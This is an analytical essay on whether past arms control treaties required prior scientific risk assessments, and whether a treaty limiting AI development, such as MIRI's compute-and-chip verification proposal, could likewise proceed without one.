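# Arms control treaties made without prior scientific risk assessments, and whether AI fits the pattern

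## The claim, the treaties and the two routes to an agreement

Arms control is the limiting of weapons by agreement between states. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022), a Washington think tank, uses the term for agreements on the research, development, production, fielding or use of particular weapons and their delivery systems. Some agreements ban a weapon, others cap the number each side may hold, and non-proliferation agreements try to keep the underlying technology away from states that lack it. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examines 128 such treaties dating from 1817 to 2021.

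On environmental dangers, states are usually thought to need a shared scientific picture before they will bind themselves in this way. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) calls shared scientific understanding "a necessary precondition" for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, though it adds that such understanding does not guarantee cooperation. Past weapons treaties seem not to have required it. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), attributes the US–Soviet arms reductions to strategic stability and reciprocity, with each rival giving something up because the other did too.

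Governments concluded the main weapons treaties without first agreeing on a scientific assessment of the danger, which suggests that a treaty on artificial intelligence may not need one either.

The claim combines a historical statement, which can be checked treaty by treaty, with an inference about AI. The inference also requires AI to resemble those weapons in whatever respect allowed governments to agree, so it could fail even if the history is right. The word "may" in the claim is important too, because one treaty concluded without an agreed assessment refutes the view that every treaty needs one but leaves open whether an assessment would have produced a better or earlier treaty.

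The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* rejects merely preparing for a later shutdown, because the situation may not get much clearer before it is too late. A United Nations scientific panel on AI has described a similar problem, which it calls an "evidence dilemma". According to The Next Web (2026), the panel argues that policymakers want reliable data before they legislate, but the technology has often moved on by the time enough data exists.

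### Assessments and routes

A scientific risk assessment is a published expert judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is. A secret intelligence estimate of a rival's missile force does not qualify, and neither does a petition in which scientists condemn a weapon without estimating anything. A consensus assessment is a scientific risk assessment that experts from many countries have agreed on, usually at the request of governments. The standard example is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. SWP (2025), a German foreign-policy institute, describes the panel's core function as creating a "politically legitimized consensus". Legitimacy matters because a government can dismiss a rival's national study, however good it is, as an argument for the rival's own policy.

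The UN panel on AI is the same kind of body. eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* reports that its mandate allows it to document scientific consensus but not to prescribe policy. So a consensus assessment of AI has at least begun, and the practical dispute is whether governments must wait for it before negotiating.

On the assessment-first route, states negotiate because an earlier consensus assessment gave them a reason to. On the interest-and-events route, states negotiate without a prior consensus assessment, because of political events and their own strategic calculation, meaning a government's judgement of what a weapon, or a limit on it, does for its security against rivals. Many real cases will not fit either route neatly. A report may appear halfway through the talks, or negotiators may ignore it.

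Some quantitative evidence favours the interest-and-events route, although it concerns the strictness of treaties and not their origin. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, scored treaties on the intensity of their verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. The 1991 US–Soviet START treaty scored 58.69 and the Biological Weapons Convention 18.82, but it is implausible that germ weapons are only a third as dangerous as missiles. The Centre concluded that political conditions during negotiation explain the scores of the Convention and a few other outliers better than the danger of the weapons does.

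### Four kinds of scientific input

A treaty made without a prior consensus assessment can still draw on science, and most modern arms control has done so. Even FIIA, which stresses strategic logic, credits an epistemic community (a network of experts who share a way of understanding a problem and carry it into government policy) with supplying the knowledge behind safeguards against nuclear proliferation. Scientists have advised arms negotiators on at least four matters, and only the first is risk assessment.

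The first is harm. The League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, produced an early report on it in 1924. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders, 2025) recounts that the League's Assembly wanted to know the probable effects of chemical discoveries in future wars. A committee of one British politician and three military officers asked leading researchers, and four chemists and four bacteriologists replied. The resulting report described what war gases do to people, animals and vegetation, and concluded that nobody had yet found a way to protect civilians.

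The same report also contains advice on military utility, a separate question about how useful a weapon is in war or for deterrence. The experts had typhus, cholera and plague in mind, and they struggled to see how an army would use them, since no one could measure or confine their spread. They expected bacteria to lose their potency if left to dry on metal, and they doubted that a germ-filled shell would deliver live germs after the shock and heat of firing and explosion. The one method that worried them was dropping germ-filled glass globes from aeroplanes.

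Uncontrollable spread makes a weapon both more frightening and less useful, so a scientific finding that a weapon would spread this way can push a government towards a ban for either reason. A government that gives up a weapon because its scientists call it useless has acted on scientific advice, but not on a risk assessment.

Verifying a treaty takes different scientific work from assessing harm. Seismologists in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so a ban on all tests seemed to require inspectors on the ground. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that neither number came from technical experts and that each reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept. Daley also gives a contrasting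 example, in which the Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the verification system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. International scientific work can therefore come well before a treaty without being about harm. Many treaties also do without verification, since Wan and colleagues found that nearly 40% of their 128 agreements have no oversight of any kind.

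Finally, scientists help to settle what exactly a treaty prohibits. This is hard for dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military uses. Several of the gases used in the First World War were ordinary industrial chemicals, so a sub-committee at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 concluded that no one could restrict the manufacture of any particular gas. Technical committees of the League later worked out the General Purpose Criterion. Under this rule, a substance is allowed or prohibited according to the purpose for which someone makes or holds it, so a factory may keep a chemical for dyes that an army may not keep for shells. Zanders traces the definitions in both the Biological and the Chemical Weapons Conventions to this idea. Such advice can shape the whole text of a treaty, even if governments decided to negotiate it for other reasons.

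### Four questions for each treaty

To place a treaty on one route or the other, one has to ask about the first kind of advice, the advice on harm, and about its timing:

1. Was there an international expert report on the harm?
2. Did it come before governments took their positions?
3. Did the people who decided use it?
4. Did governments agree on the danger before they agreed on the treaty?

The second question is about when governments settled their positions, because a report may come out years before the signing ceremony but after every government has made up its mind. The third is the hardest to answer, because politicians cite reports that did not influence them and absorb others without citing them. Minutes, memoirs and instructions to delegates are better evidence than speeches.

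The fourth question is separate from the first three because governments can share a view of a danger without a report. According to Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023), Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown the world what the atomic bomb did, and deep fear of nuclear war was a key motive for the treaties that followed. The preamble of the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), takes it as given that nuclear war "would have devastating consequences for all mankind". If the answer for a treaty is "no" to the first question and "yes" to the fourth, governments learned about the danger from something other than an assessment. That would confirm the historical half of the claim but make it harder to extend to AI, unless something other than an assessment also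 teaches governments about AI's dangers. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) found several arguing that there is no agreement on AI's risks comparable to the one that followed Hiroshima.

### The agreements

| Agreement | What it bans or limits | Signed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol | Use in war of chemical and bacteriological weapons | 17 June 1925 | 8 February 1928 |
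| Test ban treaty | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | 5 August 1963 | 10 October 1963 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons | 10 April 1972 | 26 March 1975 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | US and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, at first to two sites each | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 |
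| SALT I Interim Agreement | US and Soviet launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, for five years | 26 May 1972 | 3 October 1972 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | All US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 8 December 1987 | 1 June 1988 |
| START | US and Soviet long-range forces, to 6,000 treaty-counted warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | 31 July 1991 | 5 December 1994 |
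| Chemical Weapons Convention | Development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons | 13 January 1993 | 29 April 1997 |

For the two conventions, the "signed" column gives the date they opened for signature. The 1963 treaty bans underground tests only if they send radioactive debris across a border, as the US National Archives explains, but the table doesn't show this limit.

None of the four US–Soviet agreements still operates. SALT I expired in 1977, the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, START expired in 2009, and the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019, according to the US Department of Defense. The four agreements open to all states remain in force, including the Biological Weapons Convention, which has very weak verification. Strategic calculation probably played some part in those agreements too, so the end of the US–Soviet ones does not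 establish that agreements based on strategic calculation last only as long as that calculation holds.

### What the Geneva Protocol did and did not ban

The Protocol is barely a page long. Its parties accept a ban on using "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" in war and extend it to bacteriological methods of warfare. It does not restrict developing, producing or stockpiling these weapons.

Even the ban on use had limits. The parties bound themselves only "as between themselves", which, as Zanders explains, makes the Protocol a contract. A state that suffered a gas attack from another party could reply in kind. The Protocol did not protect colonies, insurgent groups or countries that had not joined, and many governments stated this in formal reservations when they ratified. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 removed these limits by having each state party separately undertake "never under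 any circumstances" to do what the treaty forbids. Most states have since withdrawn their reservations to the Protocol, which had 146 parties in April 2025.

The Protocol is also the first test of the four questions, and the result is less clear than the claim would predict. The League's 1924 report, which its Assembly had requested, was an international expert report on the harm. The eight scientists came from six countries, but they did not draft an agreed text. The committee summarised their separate opinions, so the report falls somewhat short of a consensus assessment, and the League never officially released it.

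The report was ready before the Geneva conference opened in May 1925, but the leading governments had taken their positions earlier. The wording on gas came from a treaty that five powers had signed in Washington in February 1922, before the League's committee existed. The technical advice at Washington had not favoured a ban. The sub-committee on chemical warfare thought the only practicable limit was to forbid gas attacks on cities and other large groups of non-combatants, but the American delegation overrode it with a resolution that called chemical warfare "abhorrent to civilization". France never ratified the Washington treaty because of its provisions on submarines, and it did not enter into force.

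In Zanders's account, the Geneva debates on use were largely about security. The United States had at first proposed only to stop exports of poison gas. Delegates from countries without a chemical industry objected that this would leave them helpless against countries that had one, and others worried that Russia was absent. Bacteriological weapons were added because General Kazimierz Sosnkowski of Poland insisted on including them. He argued that no one could limit the spread of germs once an army released them, and warned that future wars might threaten "whole races with extermination". The same difficulty in limiting their spread had led the League's experts to doubt the weapon's usefulness. Theodore Burton, the chief American delegate, accepted the amendment on the spot, although his instructions did not mention the subject. Zanders gives the League's earlier work some credit for how delegates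 understood both weapons, so the report may have had an indirect influence, but the debates were not about it.

Before they signed, the governments agreed on a moral judgement, which Europe had reached through the experience of gas in the First World War. The preamble, as reproduced in the ICRC's *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other* (1925), bases the prohibition on the fact that "the general opinion of the civilized world" had justly condemned the use of gas. The Protocol contains no estimate of how likely or how severe a future gas war would be.

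## The view that rivals can agree without a shared scientific assessment

Governments signed the Geneva Protocol without an agreed estimate of the danger. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin set out a theory that explains why rivals may not need one. They denied that relations between military enemies are "pure conflict and opposition", in a passage quoted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2019). They argued that both sides have an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, suffering less if one comes and spending less on preparing for it. In *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same year as the book, Schelling thought it unclear whether arms control would necessarily reduce the level of armament.

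Arms control theory assumes that the danger of a weapon is already known. A government that has paid for its own missiles does not need a panel of scientists to learn what the other side's missiles could do to its cities, but it may still fail to see that both sides would gain from restraint. The political scientist Robert Jervis made this point in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), where he described the "fundamental postulate" of arms control as the claim that hostile states almost always have important military interests in common. In the United States in the late 1950s, this claim sounded close to being soft on communism. Most people who wanted disarmament thought that it would have to wait for better relations with Moscow or that it would bring them about.

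Schelling and Halperin thought enemies could have a common interest while remaining enemies. They worried most about weapons that give a large advantage to whichever side shoots first. If such weapons exist and war seems likely, even a peaceful government has a reason to attack, because it expects to be attacked if it waits. Both governments are therefore safer if each has forces that can survive a surprise attack. Strategists who thought this way formed an epistemic community that had a part in the ABM Treaty, but they were experts in how rivals behave, not in how much harm weapons do.

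### Why two willing governments may still fail

Rivals often keep arming even when both would gain from restraint. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard explanation, which is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could seize German colonies and stop German trade, whatever the British intended. No world government exists to enforce a bargain, so a state that holds back risks being exploited by a rival that does not. Jervis argues that this fear drives the dilemma more than anything else.

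As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a weapon benefits the country that holds it by 3 and harms its rival by 5. Countries A and B each decide whether to build it, and the table gives A's result first and B's second.

| | B arms | B does not arm |
|---|---|---|
| A arms | −2, −2 | +3, −5 |
| A does not arm | −5, +3 | 0, 0 |

A gains 3 by arming whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Without a ban, both arm and end up at −2. Both would prefer a ban that held, which would leave them at 0. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game theory model in which each of two parties does better by defecting, although both would do better if both cooperated.

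Nobody in the example estimates how likely a catastrophe is. Each government only has to believe that the rival's weapon would harm it more than its own weapon would benefit it. If A's planners put the harm at 5 and B's put it at 4, the ban suits both, and they never have to compare figures. Each figure does depend on how likely the rival is to use its weapon, because a weapon the rival will never use does little harm. But each government can judge that likelihood in secret and by its own methods, as a strategic calculation rather than a scientific risk assessment.

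The example needs explicit probabilities once cheating is possible. Suppose both countries sign the ban and A considers building the weapon in secret. If B doesn't notice, A gets 3. If B notices, it arms as well and both are back at −2. If the chance that B notices is *p*, A can expect 3(1 − *p*) − 2*p* = 3 − 5*p*. A expects to lose by cheating when *p* is above 0.6, which is the weapon's value to A divided by the harm it does to B.

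If B cannot detect a breach, its expected loss under a treaty is 5 times the probability that A will cheat. An open arms race gives B −2, so B should prefer the race unless it puts that probability below 40%. If inspectors always caught a breach in time, B could do no worse under the treaty than that −2. The two governments would then argue about inspectors, and neither would have much reason to commission a study of the weapon's effects.

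Jervis drew similar lessons without the arithmetic. Inspection cannot guarantee that a rival's intentions will stay peaceful, but it makes cooperation less risky by giving warning. Splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones also reduces the risk, because each side can check whether the other kept the last bargain and loses little if it is cheated once.

However, Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough to prove that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. They regard this as the main reason arms control is so rare. In the example, if exposing secrets to inspectors lowered each country's payoff by more than 2, both would rationally choose the arms race, even though both understood the weapon perfectly.

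Governments have ranked outcomes this way. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway towards the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and observed that in the last case Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. He did not mention a fourth possibility, that neither would build. The staff officers needed no scientific assessment to see the Russian threat, but it would have helped them if someone had pointed out that option, which is roughly what Schelling and Halperin did for nuclear weapons.

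### Where the size of the harm comes back in

The theory depends on beliefs about harm more than its defenders tend to admit. Jervis pointed out in his 1991 article that neither side has much reason to strike first as long as both believe that an all-out nuclear war would devastate them both. Some American strategists instead wanted to be able to destroy more of the Soviet arsenal than the United States would lose. Arms control looks pointless or even dangerous to people who think a war can end in a meaningful advantage. So the rivals did need to share a belief about how bad the war would be, though they could get it from test explosions and the memory of Hiroshima.

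Dual-use technology is a further difficulty. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) observe in *Dual Use Deception* that almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and that states want to limit the military uses without losing the civilian ones. Suppose that the weapon in the example is also worth 4 to its holder in industry and medicine, and that a ban would sacrifice this too. Holding it is now worth 7, so if both countries hold it each gets +2, which is better than the 0 each gets under a ban. Governments would want the ban only if they thought the harm exceeded 7, so they have to know roughly how much harm the weapon can do. They can skip this estimate for a nerve gas with no other use, but it is hard to avoid for a technology with large civilian economic benefits.

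### What 128 agreements show about verification

If fear of cheating is the main obstacle to agreement, most arms control agreements should include verification. The findings of Wan and colleagues only partly support this. They sorted 128 agreements by how closely anyone checks on the parties. In the strictest category, an independent body has the right to inspect. Below that, states report on themselves and nobody confirms the reports, and lower still the parties can only raise concerns with each other. The largest group, roughly 50 agreements, has no oversight at all.

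States made 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, a US–Russian treaty and one of two verified agreements from the 2010s, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that verification needs mutual trust at a moment when both sides are highly vulnerable, and that this condition held from the late Cold War until the optimism after the Soviet collapse faded. Scientific assessment is not part of their explanation.

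An unchecked ban should tempt everyone to cheat, but the theory can still account for the many treaties without oversight, because states may do without inspectors when they hardly want the weapon they are giving up. In the example, if a weapon is worth only 0.5 to its holder but does 5 units of harm to the rival, a 10% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, and ordinary espionage might provide that. States may also sign such treaties because they are easy to break, and a count of treaty texts cannot distinguish between the two motives.

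Wan and colleagues' counts are probably more reliable than their explanation. They took their data from the Alva Myrdal Centre's database of agreements, but they did the analysis in April 2026 at a two-day research sprint with about 60 participants. They inferred the importance of trust and vulnerability from the dates of the treaties and did not measure either. They also offer a second version of the explanation, in which the most durable verification arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way of knowing about it, which sounds more like distrust than trust. Because they did not record what scientific work came before each agreement, the fact that they don't mention assessments is weak evidence that assessments made no difference.

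### The argument applied to AI

Several writers have applied this view to AI, though they disagree about what would make governments negotiate. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of a book on AI governance by Matthijs Maas, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, and the United Nations followed the Second. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, grew out of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the taboo against chemical weapons owes much to trench warfare in the First World War. He contrasts these cases with climate change, where the scientific consensus is fairly clear but action remains difficult. On AI, he sees no consensus and even less willingness to act together.

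Chesterman's climate example shows that a consensus assessment is not enough to produce action, but his claim about crises has weaker support. He bases it on a handful of cases, all of which he could pick because an institution followed, and the IAEA began work only in 1957, twelve years after the bombs fell. He also acknowledges that governments acted swiftly to protect the ozone layer, but he names no catastrophe that pushed them. Another part of his review poses a bigger problem for Schelling and Halperin's theory, which assumes that governments control the weapons. Chesterman argues that private companies now make many of the most important decisions about advanced AI, such as what to build and when to release it. Two governments that agreed on everything might still have to impose the agreement on firms that had no part in negotiating it.

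Four MIRI researchers, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), want countries to act before a crisis. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they propose a coalition led by the United States and China to stop the development of superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They describe a security dilemma much like the one Jervis described. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years.

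Verification takes up much of their plan. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The ceiling is low, since they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Inspectors would monitor chips, because advanced AI needs thousands of them and they are expensive and specialised. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. MIRI's annotated draft treaty would give countries 120 days to find and move such clusters, and would create an international agency to inspect them.

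MIRI argues against waiting because it doubts that the situation will get much clearer in time. That would be a weak argument if waiting did no harm, but Scher and colleagues explain how it could. While governments wait for evidence, chips spread to more places, the supply chain becomes less concentrated, and AI may begin to speed up its own development. Any of these could make a ban impossible to verify. In the example, delay might improve a government's estimate of the 5 while pushing *p* below 0.6. If a consensus assessment arrived after that point, governments would learn from it that they should have agreed earlier.

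This argument still contains an estimate of risk. Scher and colleagues say that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. A government that put the chance at one in a million would have no such reason to sign. Under the proposal, governments don't have to agree on a number, because each can join if its own estimate is higher than it will tolerate. Scher and colleagues also expect some governments to support a halt because they fear mass unemployment, misuse or war.

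Past treaties give some precedent for such mixed motives. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes between agreements that aim at disarmament, stability, and advantage over the rival, and finds that policymakers have usually pursued several of these aims at once. MIRI's draft requires more unity because its preamble states a very strong shared view of the danger, with the parties declaring themselves alarmed that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist.

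### Scientific consensus as the way out of a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build the technology safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backed going ahead. Scientific consensus is therefore a condition for lifting the ban, not for imposing it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton among the first to sign. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that the organisers' polling found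 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo, though a campaign's own poll deserves some caution.

If a scientific assessment must come first, disagreement among scientists is a reason to delay a treaty, but under the statement it would keep a treaty in force. Part of the difference is that the statement would treat the technology like a drug, which shops may not sell until someone proves it safe, rather than like a food, which they may sell until someone proves it harmful. The experts would also be answering a different question, whether developers know how to build the technology safely. The statement does not explain how governments that disagree about the danger would come to impose the ban.

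In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a survey from July, Finke (2026) examined how eight sets of agreements deal with termination, including START, the ABM Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement and the treaties on the ozone layer. None of them sets out criteria that would end the whole treaty once met. They mostly regulate how one dissatisfied state may leave. Under the ABM Treaty, a party could withdraw if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and the Biological Weapons Convention has a similar clause that no state has used. START ran for 15 years, with the possibility of five-year extensions. Finke chose agreements that resemble a possible AI treaty, so a wider search might turn up an exception, but negotiators would probably look at these cases first.

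Finke sees advantages in tying the end of a ban to scientific progress, since this condition could track the real level of risk better than a fixed date. But states might reject it. A council of experts might weigh unemployment against loss of control over AI differently from a particular government, or be more or less cautious than the governments collectively. Parties would see this as a loss of sovereignty, and some would stay out of the treaty as a result. Governments that will not let scientists decide when they must sign a treaty may also refuse to let them decide when they can leave.

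Finke's own recommendation is a compromise in which limits on AI training would start at once and last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits for two more years or let them end. Any state could withdraw at four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke compares this to the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, in which governments committed themselves to research and left binding cuts for later, though the AI plan would put restrictions before the agreed science. This order depends partly on Finke's assumption that the parties take the danger of AI as seriously as governments took nuclear war in the 1960s. Governments would therefore need to share that conviction before they negotiate, even if no panel has put it in writing.

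### Crises that produce no treaty

Anyone who holds that interests and events are enough to produce agreement has to explain why so many frightening events lead to none. The first agreement to limit nuclear weapons in the table of treaties came 18 years after Hiroshima. It followed the Cuban Missile Crisis by only ten months, but earlier confrontations had produced no such agreement. Military AI has already had events of this kind. Wan and colleagues describe the American missile that destroyed a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, and press investigators traced the likely cause to an AI-driven targeting system using out-of-date data. The major powers continued to resist binding rules for autonomous weapons. Chesterman adds that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

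The theory can accommodate these cases because a crisis changes the payoffs and may make a ban more or less attractive. A near miss can convince both sides that an arms race is worse for them than they had thought. A war can raise the value of a weapon to a country under attack. If the weapon in the example were worth 6 to its holder instead of 3, both countries would prefer an arms race at +1 each to a ban at 0. Such events also do little when one side does not want a bargain. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforcement questions matter only once both rivals are open in principle to a deal, and judges that today they are not.

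Some political scientists explain agreements between rivals by changes inside the rival states. Jervis wrote in 1991 that arms control had succeeded less because of technical breakthroughs or clever ideas than because the Soviet system had changed under Mikhail Gorbachev. Jane Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement*, as summarised by New Books Network, similarly argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make agreement between adversaries possible. These accounts make it more plausible that interests and events led to past treaties, but they also make that explanation harder to refute. Most years contain a crisis or a change of leader somewhere, so a historian can nearly always find one shortly before a treaty. An event counts as evidence only if it shows up in what negotiators wrote and decided at the time.

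For AI, the most serious version of the objection is that a crisis might create the will for a treaty before anyone can verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) apply Schelling's logic to military AI in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Arms inspectors have relied on physical measurements that experts from either side can check, but no comparable method can establish that an AI system will not cause harm. Fujimoto and Benz think the time for AI arms control may not have come, and recommend measures to increase transparency between militaries in the meantime.

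Scher and colleagues want a complete agreement ready for when leaders are willing to act. It would avoid part of the difficulty by relying on inspections of training runs and chips, which can be counted, instead of predictions of how a model will behave. But better algorithms could make AI more capable without more chips, so the agreement would also ban some kinds of research. Enforcing that ban would require interviews and whistleblowers as well as inspectors. A country that suspected a rival of hiding a laboratory would have much less evidence than one that suspected a hidden missile silo.

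## The view that a shared scientific assessment has to come first

Governments have little use for inspectors if they see nothing worth banning. People who want a scientific assessment first think that, for some dangers, only science can show governments that there is something to ban. Pouget and colleagues make this case for AI in a paper that grew out of a July 2024 workshop held jointly by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative. In their summary they call a shared picture "an important first step toward collective action", which is a milder claim than their line about a "necessary precondition".

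Even writers who repeat the stronger claim do not always apply it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) quotes the line about a precondition, but lists building scientific consensus as one of five processes that support an agreement, alongside standards, auditing, verification and incentives. It proposes a treaty that would set a threshold for training computation, above which developers would need strict oversight, and that would adapt as research continues. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) calls on the largest AI research conference to organise agreement among scientists. Bommasani concedes that governments have set important policies without consulting scientists, but he thinks this is a good reason to speed up the science.

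### Harm that nobody intends

The view is strongest for pollution. Engineers design a missile to do harm, and its owner usually wants rivals to know that, whereas the damage from a factory burning coal is a by-product that may appear decades later and thousands of kilometres away. Because no enemy is using that damage as a threat, military planners have no reason to look for it. A country that cuts its emissions also pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, because the gases mix through the entire atmosphere. Its finance minister will want evidence that the damage is real, and that requires measurements.

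Governments also have reason to distrust each other's national studies of a pollutant. A country that earns a lot from the activity that emits it gains if others think the damage is small, while a low-lying island gains if they think the damage is large.

For an invented example to compare with the one about weapons, suppose an activity is worth 3 to each of two countries. If both carry on with it, there is a probability *p* of damage that would be a loss of 10 for each. (In the weapons example, *p* was the chance of noticing a breach.) Each country's expected gain is then 3 − 10*p* if both carry on and 0 under a ban, so a ban is better for them only if *p* is above 0.3.

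| A country's estimate of *p* | Expected result if both carry on | Result under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +2 | 0 |
| 0.35 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −2 | 0 |

If country A estimates the danger at 0.1 and country B estimates it at 0.5, they cannot agree on a ban. Better inspection would not help, because A would not want the ban even if everyone kept it. A's estimate has to rise, and a report that raised it to 0.35 would be enough, although B would still think the danger greater.

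A payment can sometimes secure a ban without a shared assessment. B estimates that it would gain 2 from a ban and A estimates that it would lose 2, so no payment would leave both better off. If B put the probability at 0.6, it would expect to gain 3 and could pay A 2.5 to accept the ban. Both would then be better off by their own estimates, and neither would have had to change its mind. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, agreed in 1990 to a fund that covers some of developing countries' costs, although those countries had objected mainly to the expense and not the science.

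As with weapons, governments could estimate a pollutant's risk in secret, but their estimates would start lower. Before any research, a government's estimate for an invisible by-product is close to zero, whereas its estimate for a rival's bomb is high from the day of the first test. A pollutant that caused an obvious catastrophe might push governments' estimates past 0.3 without a panel, and a weapon with hidden effects might need one. So whether an assessment has to come first depends on how visible the danger is, and only indirectly on whether it is a weapon.

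### The climate panel and the 1992 convention

The UN created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its mandate, as Bommasani quotes it, covered the science, the social and economic impact, possible responses, and elements for "a possible future international convention on climate". Some governments therefore had a treaty in mind before the panel began its work. Others may have wanted to delay action. According to *May 28, 1990* (2025), a post on the climate history blog All Our Yesterdays, the United States pressed for the panel to avoid a repeat of the ozone negotiations, in which politicians felt that scientists they could not control had rushed governments into action.

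The panel finished its first report in 1990. According to Surf Wiki's *IPCC First Assessment Report*, the scientists were certain that human emissions were substantially increasing the concentrations of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. They forecast warming of about 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing as before, and calculated that holding carbon dioxide at its 1990 concentration would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. They expected measurements to take ten years or more to confirm the stronger greenhouse effect beyond doubt.

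They also left the decision to governments. The IPCC's *Overview* included "suggestions as to the factors which might form the basis for negotiations", but according to the IPCC, its working group on responses had no mandate to choose or recommend political actions. In December 1990 the UN General Assembly set up a negotiating committee, which began meeting in February 1991. Governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in May 1992, and it entered into force in March 1994.

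The timing matches the assessment-first route almost exactly, since negotiations opened within months of the report. The report's influence on the content of the treaty is harder to see. The convention adopts the goal of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents dangerous interference with the climate, but not the cuts that scientists had told governments stabilisation would require. It sets no binding target for any country, and the United States opposed such targets throughout the talks.

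### How governments approve the reports

The IPCC's procedure is the main reason its reports carry more political weight than a national study. Governments and organisations nominate experts. Bommasani describes how a bureau then chooses authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions, disciplines and gender. The authors seek agreement through discussion, without voting. Where they cannot agree, they use standard terms tied to probability ranges or describe the competing interpretations.

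Governments then accept the long scientific chapters as a whole. Under the panel's procedures, this means that the material is "comprehensive, objective and balanced" even though nobody has discussed it line by line (IPCC, 2018). Representatives of 195 governments must, however, approve every line of the short Summary for Policymakers. Once governments have accepted the chapters, authors may change them only to correct minor errors or to make them consistent with the summary (IPCC, 2024). An edit that diplomats win in the summary can therefore lead to a change in the chapters.

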